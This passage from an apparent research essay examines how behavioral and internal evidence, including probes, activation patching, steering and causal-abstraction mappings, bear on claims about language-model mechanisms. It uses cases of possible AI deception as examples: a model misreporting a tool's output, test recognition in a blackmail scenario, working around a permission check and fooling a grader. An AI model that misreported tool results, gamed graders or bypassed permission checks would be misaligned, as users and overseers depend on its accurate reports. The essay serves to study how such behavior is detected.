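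A positive control would help with the second problem. Researchers could instruct the model to lie about a tool's output and check whether the deception features become active before the lie. If they do, their inactivity before the answer of 491 would be much better evidence that the model had no plan to deceive.

The two hypotheses also make different predictions:

| Change | If the precomputed answer caused the report | If an intention to deceive caused it |
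|---|---|---|
| Suppress the internal state for "ends in 91" | The model reports 492 | The model still avoids reporting 492 |
| Use a sum too hard to compute without the tool | The model reports the tool's answer | The model may still misreport it |
| Let the user see the tool's output | Little changes | The model misreports less often |

The first of these tests is internal, and the other two are behavioral. Suppressing the precomputed answer would be especially informative because it would test a causal effect directly, while an attribution graph only estimates such effects. Letting the user see the output resembles a test Shkolnikov recommends, which checks whether a model's preference for a false statement depends on what the listener knows.

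The behavior is still a safety problem even if the precomputed answer fully explains it, because someone who relies on the model to report what a tool returned needs an accurate report.

### Does this postpone every verdict?

One objection is that a researcher who can always blame an assumption and run another control never has to reach a conclusion.

Researchers who suspend judgment between two hypotheses still have something to report. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) allows four verdicts on whether a model has and uses a certain kind of representation. "Unsupported" means there isn't good evidence of the representation. "Present-only" means researchers can read it from the activations but have not shown that the model uses it. "Causal-use" requires evidence from interventions or similar tests, along with other checks. "Undetermined" applies when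 the evidence is incomplete or the checks fail or conflict. A team can publish any of these verdicts and explain what evidence would change it.

Researchers can also use probabilities to decide when to stop checking an assumption. In the earlier example, raising the chance that the internal test was sound from 0.7 to 0.95 reduced the probability of the hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.07. Raising that chance to 0.99 would reduce the hypothesis's probability only to about 0.02. Few decisions would depend on that difference, so the researcher could reasonably stop.

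The objection is more serious when a decision can't wait for the next control, as in an audit with a deadline. The auditor then has to act on the current probabilities and how bad each possible mistake would be. Always trusting one source would be quicker, but no more accurate if the assumptions behind that source were false.

### Can a hypothesis survive forever?

A related objection is that people can protect a favorite hypothesis by revising it after every failure. Someone convinced that a model is scheming could respond to a negative probe result by claiming the plan is stored elsewhere, and to a failed edit by claiming the model has a backup.

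The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that such revisions are always possible. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) explains that he therefore judged a series of hypotheses instead of a single one. In his view, scientists should consider a hypothesis falsified when it is replaced by a rival that fits the evidence and has more empirical content, meaning that it makes more claims that observations could contradict. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes his related contrast between progressive revisions and degenerate ones, which serve only to save the core theory from the data. The proposal of an eighth planet was progressive because astronomers could use it to work out where to point their telescopes.

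The same standard applies to the claim that Opus 4.6 planned to deceive the user but the features missed the plan. The claim is worth pursuing if its defenders predict, for instance, that the model will misreport less often when the user can see the tool's output. If the prediction fails and they explain that away too, without making a new prediction, they are only protecting the claim.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing is another safeguard. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. In the numerical example, a false hypothesis would pass the behavioral test half the time, so passing it is weak support. It would pass the internal test only 22 percent of the time, even allowing for the chance that the test is unsound.

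A behavioral experiment could sometimes be a more severe test than an internal one. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider a probe meant to identify which statements a model believes. People sometimes accept a statement for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. The probe could give the same reading for acceptance and belief. To tell them apart, Friedman and Duede would vary the practical stakes and the evidence in a behavioral experiment, because acceptance depends on the stakes and belief responds to the evidence.

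Researchers can also revise their methods until one gives the answer they want. If unsound tests each have a 50 percent chance of passing, someone who tries four independent tests has a 94 percent chance that at least one will pass. *What Would Falsify It?* guards against this by fixing every method, control and decision rule before looking at the final test data, and by analyzing those data only once. Researchers could improve their methods on separate development data, but they could not replace a method because it failed the final test.

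Lakatos's standard helps less when no better theory is available. Astronomers knew that Newton's theory didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit long before they had a theory that did, and they had good reason to keep using Newton's theory for other planets. Interpretability researchers may likewise have to keep a proposed mechanism that has failed some tests, and rely on it only for the kinds of inputs and edits where its predictions have succeeded.

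## When many mechanisms fit the same evidence

When a mechanism makes a wrong prediction about an internal edit, a researcher can keep the mechanism and try another mapping from its variables to the network's activations. If there were always a mapping that made the predictions correct, internal tests could never refute a mechanism that matches the network's behavior, and a conflict between internal and behavioral evidence would only mean that the researcher hadn't found the right mapping yet.

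### Rescuing M

The two circuits for the same-or-different task show how such a rescue works. M checks whether each pair matches (*B*1 and *B*2) and compares the results. M\* works out the whole answer in *D*2. Its other variable, *D*1, records whether the first pair matches but affects nothing. When a researcher mapped *B*1 to *D*1 in a system that works like M\*, M correctly predicted the results of only half of the swaps.

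Geiger, Harding and Icard give a translation that turns M\* into M. *B*1 still corresponds to *D*1, but *B*2 is now 1 if *D*1 equals *D*2, and 0 otherwise:

| *D*1 | *D*2 (the system's answer) | *B*1 | *B*2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the original test on the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the researcher changed *D*1 from 1 to 0 and the answer stayed "yes", although M predicted "no". Under the new mapping, that edit changed both *B*1 and *B*2, and M predicts "yes" when both are 0. To change *B*1 alone, the researcher has to set both *D*1 and *D*2 to 0. The system then answers "no", as M predicts. The results of all 256 swaps of *B*1 and all 256 swaps of *B*2 now match M's predictions.

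This success means very little because *D*2 holds the system's answer. Changing *B*1 under the new mapping overwrites that answer with the one M predicts.

### A proof that a suitable mapping always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this kind of rescue is almost always possible. They allow a mapping to recode the activations at each layer in any reversible way before assigning the new coordinates to variables. Their theorem has five assumptions:

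1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that this holds with probability 1 for untrained transformers, if the numbers have unlimited precision. They also found no collisions among 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network.
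3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some mapping. The abstraction holds under all interventions that use values the inputs can produce, including swaps of several variables at once.

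The proof builds the mapping layer by layer. Each input produces different activations, so the activations are enough to identify the input. Sutter and colleagues recode the activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable, because the input determines the variable's value.

A swap combines coordinates from different inputs. Many of these combinations never occur in a normal run, so Sutter and colleagues can choose which activations they correspond to. They choose activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm would produce after the swap. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Slightly different activations produce the same output, so there are always enough unused ones for every combination.

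The mapping therefore contains the algorithm's answer to every swap, just as rescuing M put M's answer into *D*2. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. Their theorem doesn't imply that anyone could find the mapping from limited data, or that a mapping found that way would work on new inputs.

Even under the theorem, an algorithm that predicts the wrong behavior still fails, because the mapping can't reinterpret the network's inputs or outputs. This makes the objection more serious for the view that behavioral and internal evidence test one mechanism on equal terms. With unrestricted mappings, only a failed behavioral prediction counts against the mechanism, since a failed internal prediction counts only against the mapping.

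### What flexible mappings did in practice

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether they could learn such mappings. They compared mappings to individual neurons, linear mappings (which rotate or reflect the activations first), and non-linear mappings (which recode the activations with a separate reversible neural network).

On the same-or-different task, M's variables seemed easy to find with linear mappings in the early layers of a trained network and much harder to find in the third. With non-linear mappings, this difference disappeared, and interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. Non-linear mappings even reached over 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

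Sutter and colleagues got more extreme results with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear mappings reached 100 percent on untrained models of every size, even though these models can't do the task.

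Untrained models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so this result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. It also shows why researchers need to run behavioral tests alongside internal ones. The score counted only runs with a swap, and simply having an untrained model complete the sentences without one would have ruled out the algorithm.

For one algorithm, which copies the first object in the same-or-different task and then computes the answer in a single step, the score stayed near 50 percent under every kind of mapping. A non-linear mapping could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1,280,000, so the recoding network was probably too small. This was the only algorithm whose mappings were strikingly hard to find, although Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the mappings in these experiments that way in general.

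The most informative experiments were positive controls, in which Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a known algorithm. Each input had three pairs of objects, and the answer was "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one other pair did too. One algorithm checks whether the second pair matches and, separately, whether either of the others does. The other checks whether the first and second pairs both match, and whether the second and third both do. With linear mappings, the algorithm a network used scored almost perfectly, while the other scored about 75 percent in one network and 65 percent in the other network. With non-linear mappings, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so a researcher using those mappings could not have told which algorithm either network used.

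### The same problem in philosophy

Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. On a simple definition of computation, a physical object implements a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's steps. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, so someone could pair each state with a step of a chess program and conclude that the rock plays chess. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) used triviality arguments like this one against simple definitions.

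David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementing a computation takes more than a matching sequence of states. Each component of the computation's state must correspond to a part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the computation requires. This excludes the rock, because warming it differently would not make it respond to a different chess move.

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it satisfies causal requirements like these. Each variable gets its own coordinate, and changing that coordinate has the predicted effect. But a coordinate may depend on every neuron in its layer in an arbitrarily complicated way, so requiring a separate one for each variable doesn't help much.

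They accept the conclusion. In their view, a network does implement an algorithm under such a mapping, because a researcher can use the mapping to control the network. But they say that not every true claim of this kind explains the network's behavior, and they think a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do in new situations.

### Many explanations of one small network

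Even without elaborate recodings, several mechanisms can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. A network can compute XOR in many ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

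The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search it exhaustively in two ways. They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85. These parts had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

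The 159 mappings are more worrying than the 45,543 interpretations for anyone who relies on interventions, because the mappings also predicted the effects of swaps. The interpretations only had to be consistent with the activations the network normally produces. Some of the mappings may be harmless duplicates, since a network can hold the same information in two places. But two different algorithms passed the same internal test on the same network, so the test could not distinguish between them.

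When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though using more than four gates made no clear further difference. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but nobody can search one exhaustively to check.

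A poor choice of test inputs can also make a wrong mechanism look right. Suppose a system copies its first input to an intermediate state, copies that state to the output, and ignores its second input. If the two inputs are equal in every test, either (0, 0) or (1, 1), a researcher who hypothesizes that the system copies the *second* input will correctly predict every output and the effect of every edit to the intermediate state. The mistake shows up only when the inputs differ, as in (1, 0), where the system outputs 1 and the researcher expects 0.

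The hypothesis predicts the output as long as the inputs stay equal, but it is wrong about which input causes it. In Woodward's terms, the researcher never intervened on one input while holding the other fixed. Auditors could make the same mistake if every artificial scenario in their tests were long and every realistic one short. An internal state that tracks length would then look just like one that tracks whether the model recognizes a test.

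### Restricting mappings to linear ones

The simplest reply to the theorem is to forbid complicated recodings. Requiring them to be linear is enough to refute M again in the system that works like M\*. After a linear recoding of *D*1 and *D*2, the value of *D*2 is the sum of one amount from the coordinate for *B*1 and another from the coordinate for *B*2. Under M, *D*2 must be 1 when *B*1 and *B*2 are both 1 or both 0, and 0 in the two mixed cases. The two matching cases add up the same four amounts as the two mixed cases, so their totals must be equal. Under M the totals would be 2 and 0, so no linear recoding can make the system fit M.

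The positive controls support the same conclusion, since only the simpler mappings could distinguish the algorithm a network used from its rival. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings also scored higher as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible mappings scored close to 100 percent throughout training.

But a network may actually use a non-linear code. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol in the direction of an activation and the symbol's position in the activation's size. A linear mapping cannot separate the two. They know of no pretrained large language model shown to encode a causal variable non-linearly. Still, linearity is another auxiliary assumption, so failure under every linear mapping is strong evidence against a mechanism only if linear codes are likely in that kind of network.

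Requiring the mapping to be linear doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. The 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found use whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing any linear recoding, and they still cover two algorithms.

### Preferring simpler explanations

Another reply is to prefer simple algorithms, and not only for convenience. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that learning systems tend to find compact solutions when they have to generalize, so a network is more likely to have learned a compact algorithm.

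This works best when researchers count the complexity of both the mapping and the algorithm. The mapping in the theorem's proof has to store an answer for every possible swap, so it is far more complicated than any algorithm it makes fit the network. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a better score. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which arose because a powerful enough probe can learn a property by itself instead of finding it in the network.

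Simplicity also failed to single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues. They ask whether it would make sense to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. Simplicity is a weak reason to choose between two ordinary mechanisms, though it can justify dismissing an explanation contrived to save a hypothesis.

### Comparing networks without naming the mechanism

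Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work the same way without mapping either one to an algorithm. For each network, they create variants by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then measure how closely the activations of different networks match after a linear transformation. Two networks count as having the same mechanism if one resembles the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

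Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose mechanisms they knew. They designed six mechanisms by hand for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four were based on sorting and two on counting, and they built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same mechanism, but it averaged 0.43 between different sorting mechanisms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. When the task was to complete sentences with the right name, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits.

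A low score can refute the claim that two networks share a mechanism, and choosing a new mapping can't rescue the claim. A researcher could therefore test a specific hypothesis by building a network that implements it and comparing that network with the one under study. But the method relies on linear similarity and on knowing which parts of a network don't matter. It also can't identify the mechanism of a network that resembles none of the available examples.

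### New behavior as the tie-breaker

The most promising reply is to require a mechanism and its mapping to predict behavior on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the child compares two judgments of sameness, as in M, that method should also work with arrows that point up or down. If it doesn't, the original test did not measure the ability it was meant to.

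The untrained language models failed this requirement. In the original experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names also appeared in the sentences Sutter and colleagues used to fit the mapping. When they used different names for fitting and testing, the non-linear mapping failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model and still worked perfectly on the trained one. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not been enough to detect the false match. But this experiment compared a trained model with an untrained one, so it doesn't show that testing on new names would also detect when a mapping attributes the wrong algorithm to a trained model.

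In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether known mechanisms help predict when a model will make mistakes. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether a price fell between two others. The proposed mechanism checks the price against the lower limit and the upper limit, and answers "yes" if it passes both checks. Replacing the dollar signs with lira signs reduced the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 percent, and the researchers tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

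Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the activations for one of the mechanism's variables from the new prompt and copies them into runs on prompts the model has already answered correctly. If the answers don't change as the mechanism predicts, the model probably hasn't processed the new prompt in the usual way, and the method predicts a mistake. On the lira prompts it had an AUROC of about 86 percent, compared with 63 percent for the model's confidence in its answer. It was the best method in 8 of 10 tests with altered inputs. The benefit was smaller on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the researchers knew only part of the mechanism.

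Huang and colleagues also found that high interchange intervention accuracy doesn't guarantee good predictions. Swapping activations in some early layers had strong, predictable effects, but those activations were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. The model probably computes those values whether or not it gets the answer right. When two candidates have similar accuracy on swaps, they suggest choosing the one that better predicts the model's behavior.

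We can therefore use new behavior to choose between mechanisms that pass the same internal tests. Internal evidence is still needed, because counterfactual simulation depends on knowing which activations to copy, and this method outperformed those that ignored the mechanism. New behavior also can't narrow the candidates to one, because for any finite set of tests, someone can invent another mechanism that gives the same results on all of them but differs on an untested input.

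New behavior can still refute a particular mechanism paired with a particular mapping if the researcher fixes both before seeing the new inputs. In the blackmail case, a team could find a vector for "recognizes a test" using scenarios set in companies, then test the same vector on scenarios set in hospitals. If steering with it has no effect there, the team can look for a new vector, but that would be a new hypothesis and would need its own test on a third kind of scenario.

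## Faults in internal tests, and the case for letting behavior prevail

If a team fixes its mapping before a test, it can't change the mapping afterward to save a proposed mechanism that failed, but the test can still mislead. A probe may respond to something other than the state it is named after, and an edit may change behavior through a pathway the model never uses on its own. These faults are one reason some researchers would let behavior decide when the two kinds of evidence disagree.

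### Probes that detect something else

Suppose researchers want to know which statements a model believes, so they train a probe to tell true sentences from false ones using the model's activations. Experts also tend to accept true sentences, so the probe may have learned to detect expert agreement instead. Friedman and Duede raise this problem and describe a truth probe that worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones. Later researchers found two relevant directions in the activations, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated.

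The researchers' choice of concepts also affects what they find. A model trained on moves from the board game Othello seems to keep track of the board, but probes give very different results depending on whether squares are labeled as black or white, or as belonging to the player about to move or the opponent. A team that tried only the black and white labels could wrongly conclude that the model barely represents the board.

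### Edits that produce unnatural activations

Researchers can edit an internal state to check whether the model uses it, but the edit may produce activations that no prompt would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call these divergent representations and show how easily they arise. Suppose two of a model's activations, plotted as a point, never fall outside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If a researcher takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Enough such swaps will produce some points outside the region where the model's activations normally fall, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

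Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activations so that swaps have the effects a hypothesized mechanism predicts. All three moved activations further from their natural distribution than random variation would explain. This doesn't show that earlier conclusions from these methods were wrong, because some divergence is harmless.

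If the next step in the network multiplies the activations *h* by a matrix *W*, and a vector *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Adding *v* may produce an unnatural state, but it has no effect on the rest of the computation. Whether this change is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because it could still mislead someone studying the individual weights in *W*.

Other divergences are pernicious, because they activate parts of the network that are normally silent. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, four activations feed three units:

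*u*₁ = ReLU(0.75*a*₁ + 0.25*a*₂ + 0.5*a*₄ − 0.5)

*u*₂ = ReLU(*a*₂ − 0.5)

*u*₃ = ReLU(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₃ − *a*₄)

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. There are two natural inputs of each type. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average A activations minus the average B activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activations | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Answer |
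|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit works on both B inputs, but on the first it works only by activating *u*₃, which no natural input activates. Its success on that input therefore gives no evidence about how the network normally arrives at A, even though success on both inputs seems to confirm that the added vector represents the difference between A and B.

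An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number representing the context. When the context is 0.7, the first edited input still gives A. At 0.8 it gives C, although no natural input would. A team that tested a steering vector only in short chats could miss a similar change in long ones.

To fix this, they penalize edits that produce activations far from natural ones. For each swap, they find natural inputs that already have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce, average the activations from those inputs, and train the alignment search to keep the edited activations close to that average. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a simulation, training on a version of the penalty alone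 reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 percent either way. The resulting mapping also worked better on groups of classes it had not been fitted to.

The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell the two apart. It also doesn't prevent several mappings from passing the same test. For now, their most useful advice is to report how far an edit moves the activations and to repeat the edit in other contexts.

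### The dispute over dormant routes

Researchers had argued about a special case of this problem two years earlier. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that patching one direction in a model's activations can create an "interpretability illusion".

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which always equals *x*. The first activation has no effect on the output. The second would change the output if it varied, but it is always zero.

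Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the activations for 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two axes. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output is the same as if the patch had replaced the stored input, but the third activation, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. The patch used variation in the first activation, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second, which is normally dormant.

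Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was again to complete a sentence about two people with the right name, as in the Juana and Kristi example. They searched two places for a direction that records which name came first: a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They also repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the next step.

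| What they patched | Drop in the model's preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop of more than 100 percent means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Without the ignored part, the direction in the layer lost most of its effect, as the dormant-route explanation predicts, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

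Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used. They showed that the third activation in the small network also fails the check for illusions, even though it obviously carries the input. Patching that activation from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after the ignored part is removed.

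They also regarded 4.2 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure, since their own searches on another task had reached about 85 percent. The other measure can be misleading, because a model that goes from 50.5 percent confidence in the right name to 50.25 percent has lost about half its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

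The two teams hardly disagreed about the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about 70 percent for the residual stream and 4 percent for the layer. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels in their small network depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the axes can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one.

As with steering, an edit that shifts the model's preference doesn't show that the model normally uses the edited direction. Swapping the whole layer didn't shift the preference, as it should have if the layer normally supplied the information about which name came first. Another part of the layer might cancel the effect exactly, but Makelov and colleagues considered it implausible that this would happen in layer after layer.

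Grant and colleagues later treated the case as an example of divergence. Activations don't vary along a dormant direction on natural inputs, so any edit that moves them along it produces an unnatural state. Christopher Potts co-wrote both the Grant paper and the 2024 reply. Researchers can now measure how far a patch moves the activations, which is more useful than arguing over whether to call the result an illusion.

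### CHIVE: do tools that read activations help predict behavior?

These examples show that internal tests can go wrong, but not how often internal evidence is useful. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured this with a pipeline called CHIVE, which finds odd behaviors in ordinary use and looks for their causes by editing prompts. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
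2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model will use to detect the behavior in each answer.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new answers, and measures how much more or less often the behavior occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

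In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The explanation was that Gemma relied on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

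Karvonen and colleagues treated only the measured results as the truth, because many such explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. They also removed claims about vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not replicate. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

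A predictor, which was another AI model, then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tools were a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of them helped. These are the AUROC scores for Gemma:

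| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The results for Qwen were similar. Neither making more tool calls nor reading more of the transcript's activations made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

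The predictors made at least some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a scrap of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned optimization throughout but never decompilers. From this, the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorized the association and would repeat the mistake without the surrounding code.

In another case, a user asked about the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without these descriptions, the same predictor had leaned toward the right answer.

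Successes and failures like these roughly canceled out. The autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had one.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but both were already visible in the transcript. The outputs almost never included a statement that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause explicitly for only three.

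Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether such tools are needed to come up with hypotheses. They described four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with autoencoders, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. In every case the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. For the misreported answer of 491, both models' first guess in all ten attempts was that the model under study had trusted an answer it had already worked out. The hard part was showing that this explained the behavior better than deception did.

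The experiments also served as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how prompt edits would change the models' own behavior, and both came close to the accuracy of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. In a separate test, a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted that model's behavior just as well as Qwen3-8B did, so there was no sign that a model could draw on special knowledge of its own internal states.

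### Whether the result carries over to harder cases

In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues give reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviors in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. More sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. Investigators also tend to rely on unusually specific or surprising tool outputs, which may be more informative than the average output.

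CHIVE also differs from the cases where investigators most need internal tools, because every cause in it was something in the prompt that they could edit, and anyone able to run the model could get the answer directly. No such edit is available when, for example, investigators want to find out whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested led a model to behave well. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a secret or a strange habit, where the activations contained concepts that were easy to spot because they appeared nowhere in the prompt.

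CHIVE also excluded steering and patching, because a predictor that could edit the model's activations would be close to running the experiment itself. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to find causes, but it does not show how well editing them works.

Even so, Karvonen and colleagues don't find it encouraging that the tools failed on simple behaviors whose causes are easy to check. Claims about what a model believed often imply something about causes. For example, people may be reassured to learn that a model "viewed" its workaround for a permission check as legitimate, but only because this suggests it would otherwise have respected the check. They advise treating causal claims based on such tools as "suggestive evidence" and testing them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also recommend stating which conclusions a reader could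 have reached from the transcript alone.

### What behavior can establish without a hypothesis

CHIVE is good evidence for the power of behavioral experiments, but it also shows that they need hypotheses. The result with "a" and "b" does not by itself imply anything about "upper" and "lower". To predict that those names would also cause the error, an investigator needs the hypothesis that Gemma responds to names that suggest a range. Someone who thought it responded only to the words "max" and "min" would have predicted that "upper" and "lower" would not cause the error.

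That hypothesis doesn't involve Gemma's activations, and it didn't need to. So needing a hypothesis to interpret behavior doesn't show that internal evidence is always necessary. But it does mean that a list of past outputs can't settle how a model will behave in untested cases, which matters for each of the main arguments for giving behavior priority.

Some AI safety researchers argue that evidence of misalignment has to include harmful behavior that people can understand, or it won't persuade anyone to take costly action. Suppose a deception probe responds strongly whenever a model discusses its own safety research, but nobody can find anything wrong with what the model writes. Withdrawing the model would be expensive, and skeptics could easily blame the probe. These researchers accept that internal evidence can help to interpret harmful behavior, for instance by indicating whether a model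 that ruined an experiment did so deliberately.

Others reply that doctors treat patients based on abnormal brain recordings, even without symptoms, because past cases have linked those recordings to disease. Researchers could similarly trust a probe that had reliably predicted bad behavior. Internal evidence can also lead them to an input that produces the behavior. In any case, a team can have good reason to believe something even if it can't yet persuade others.

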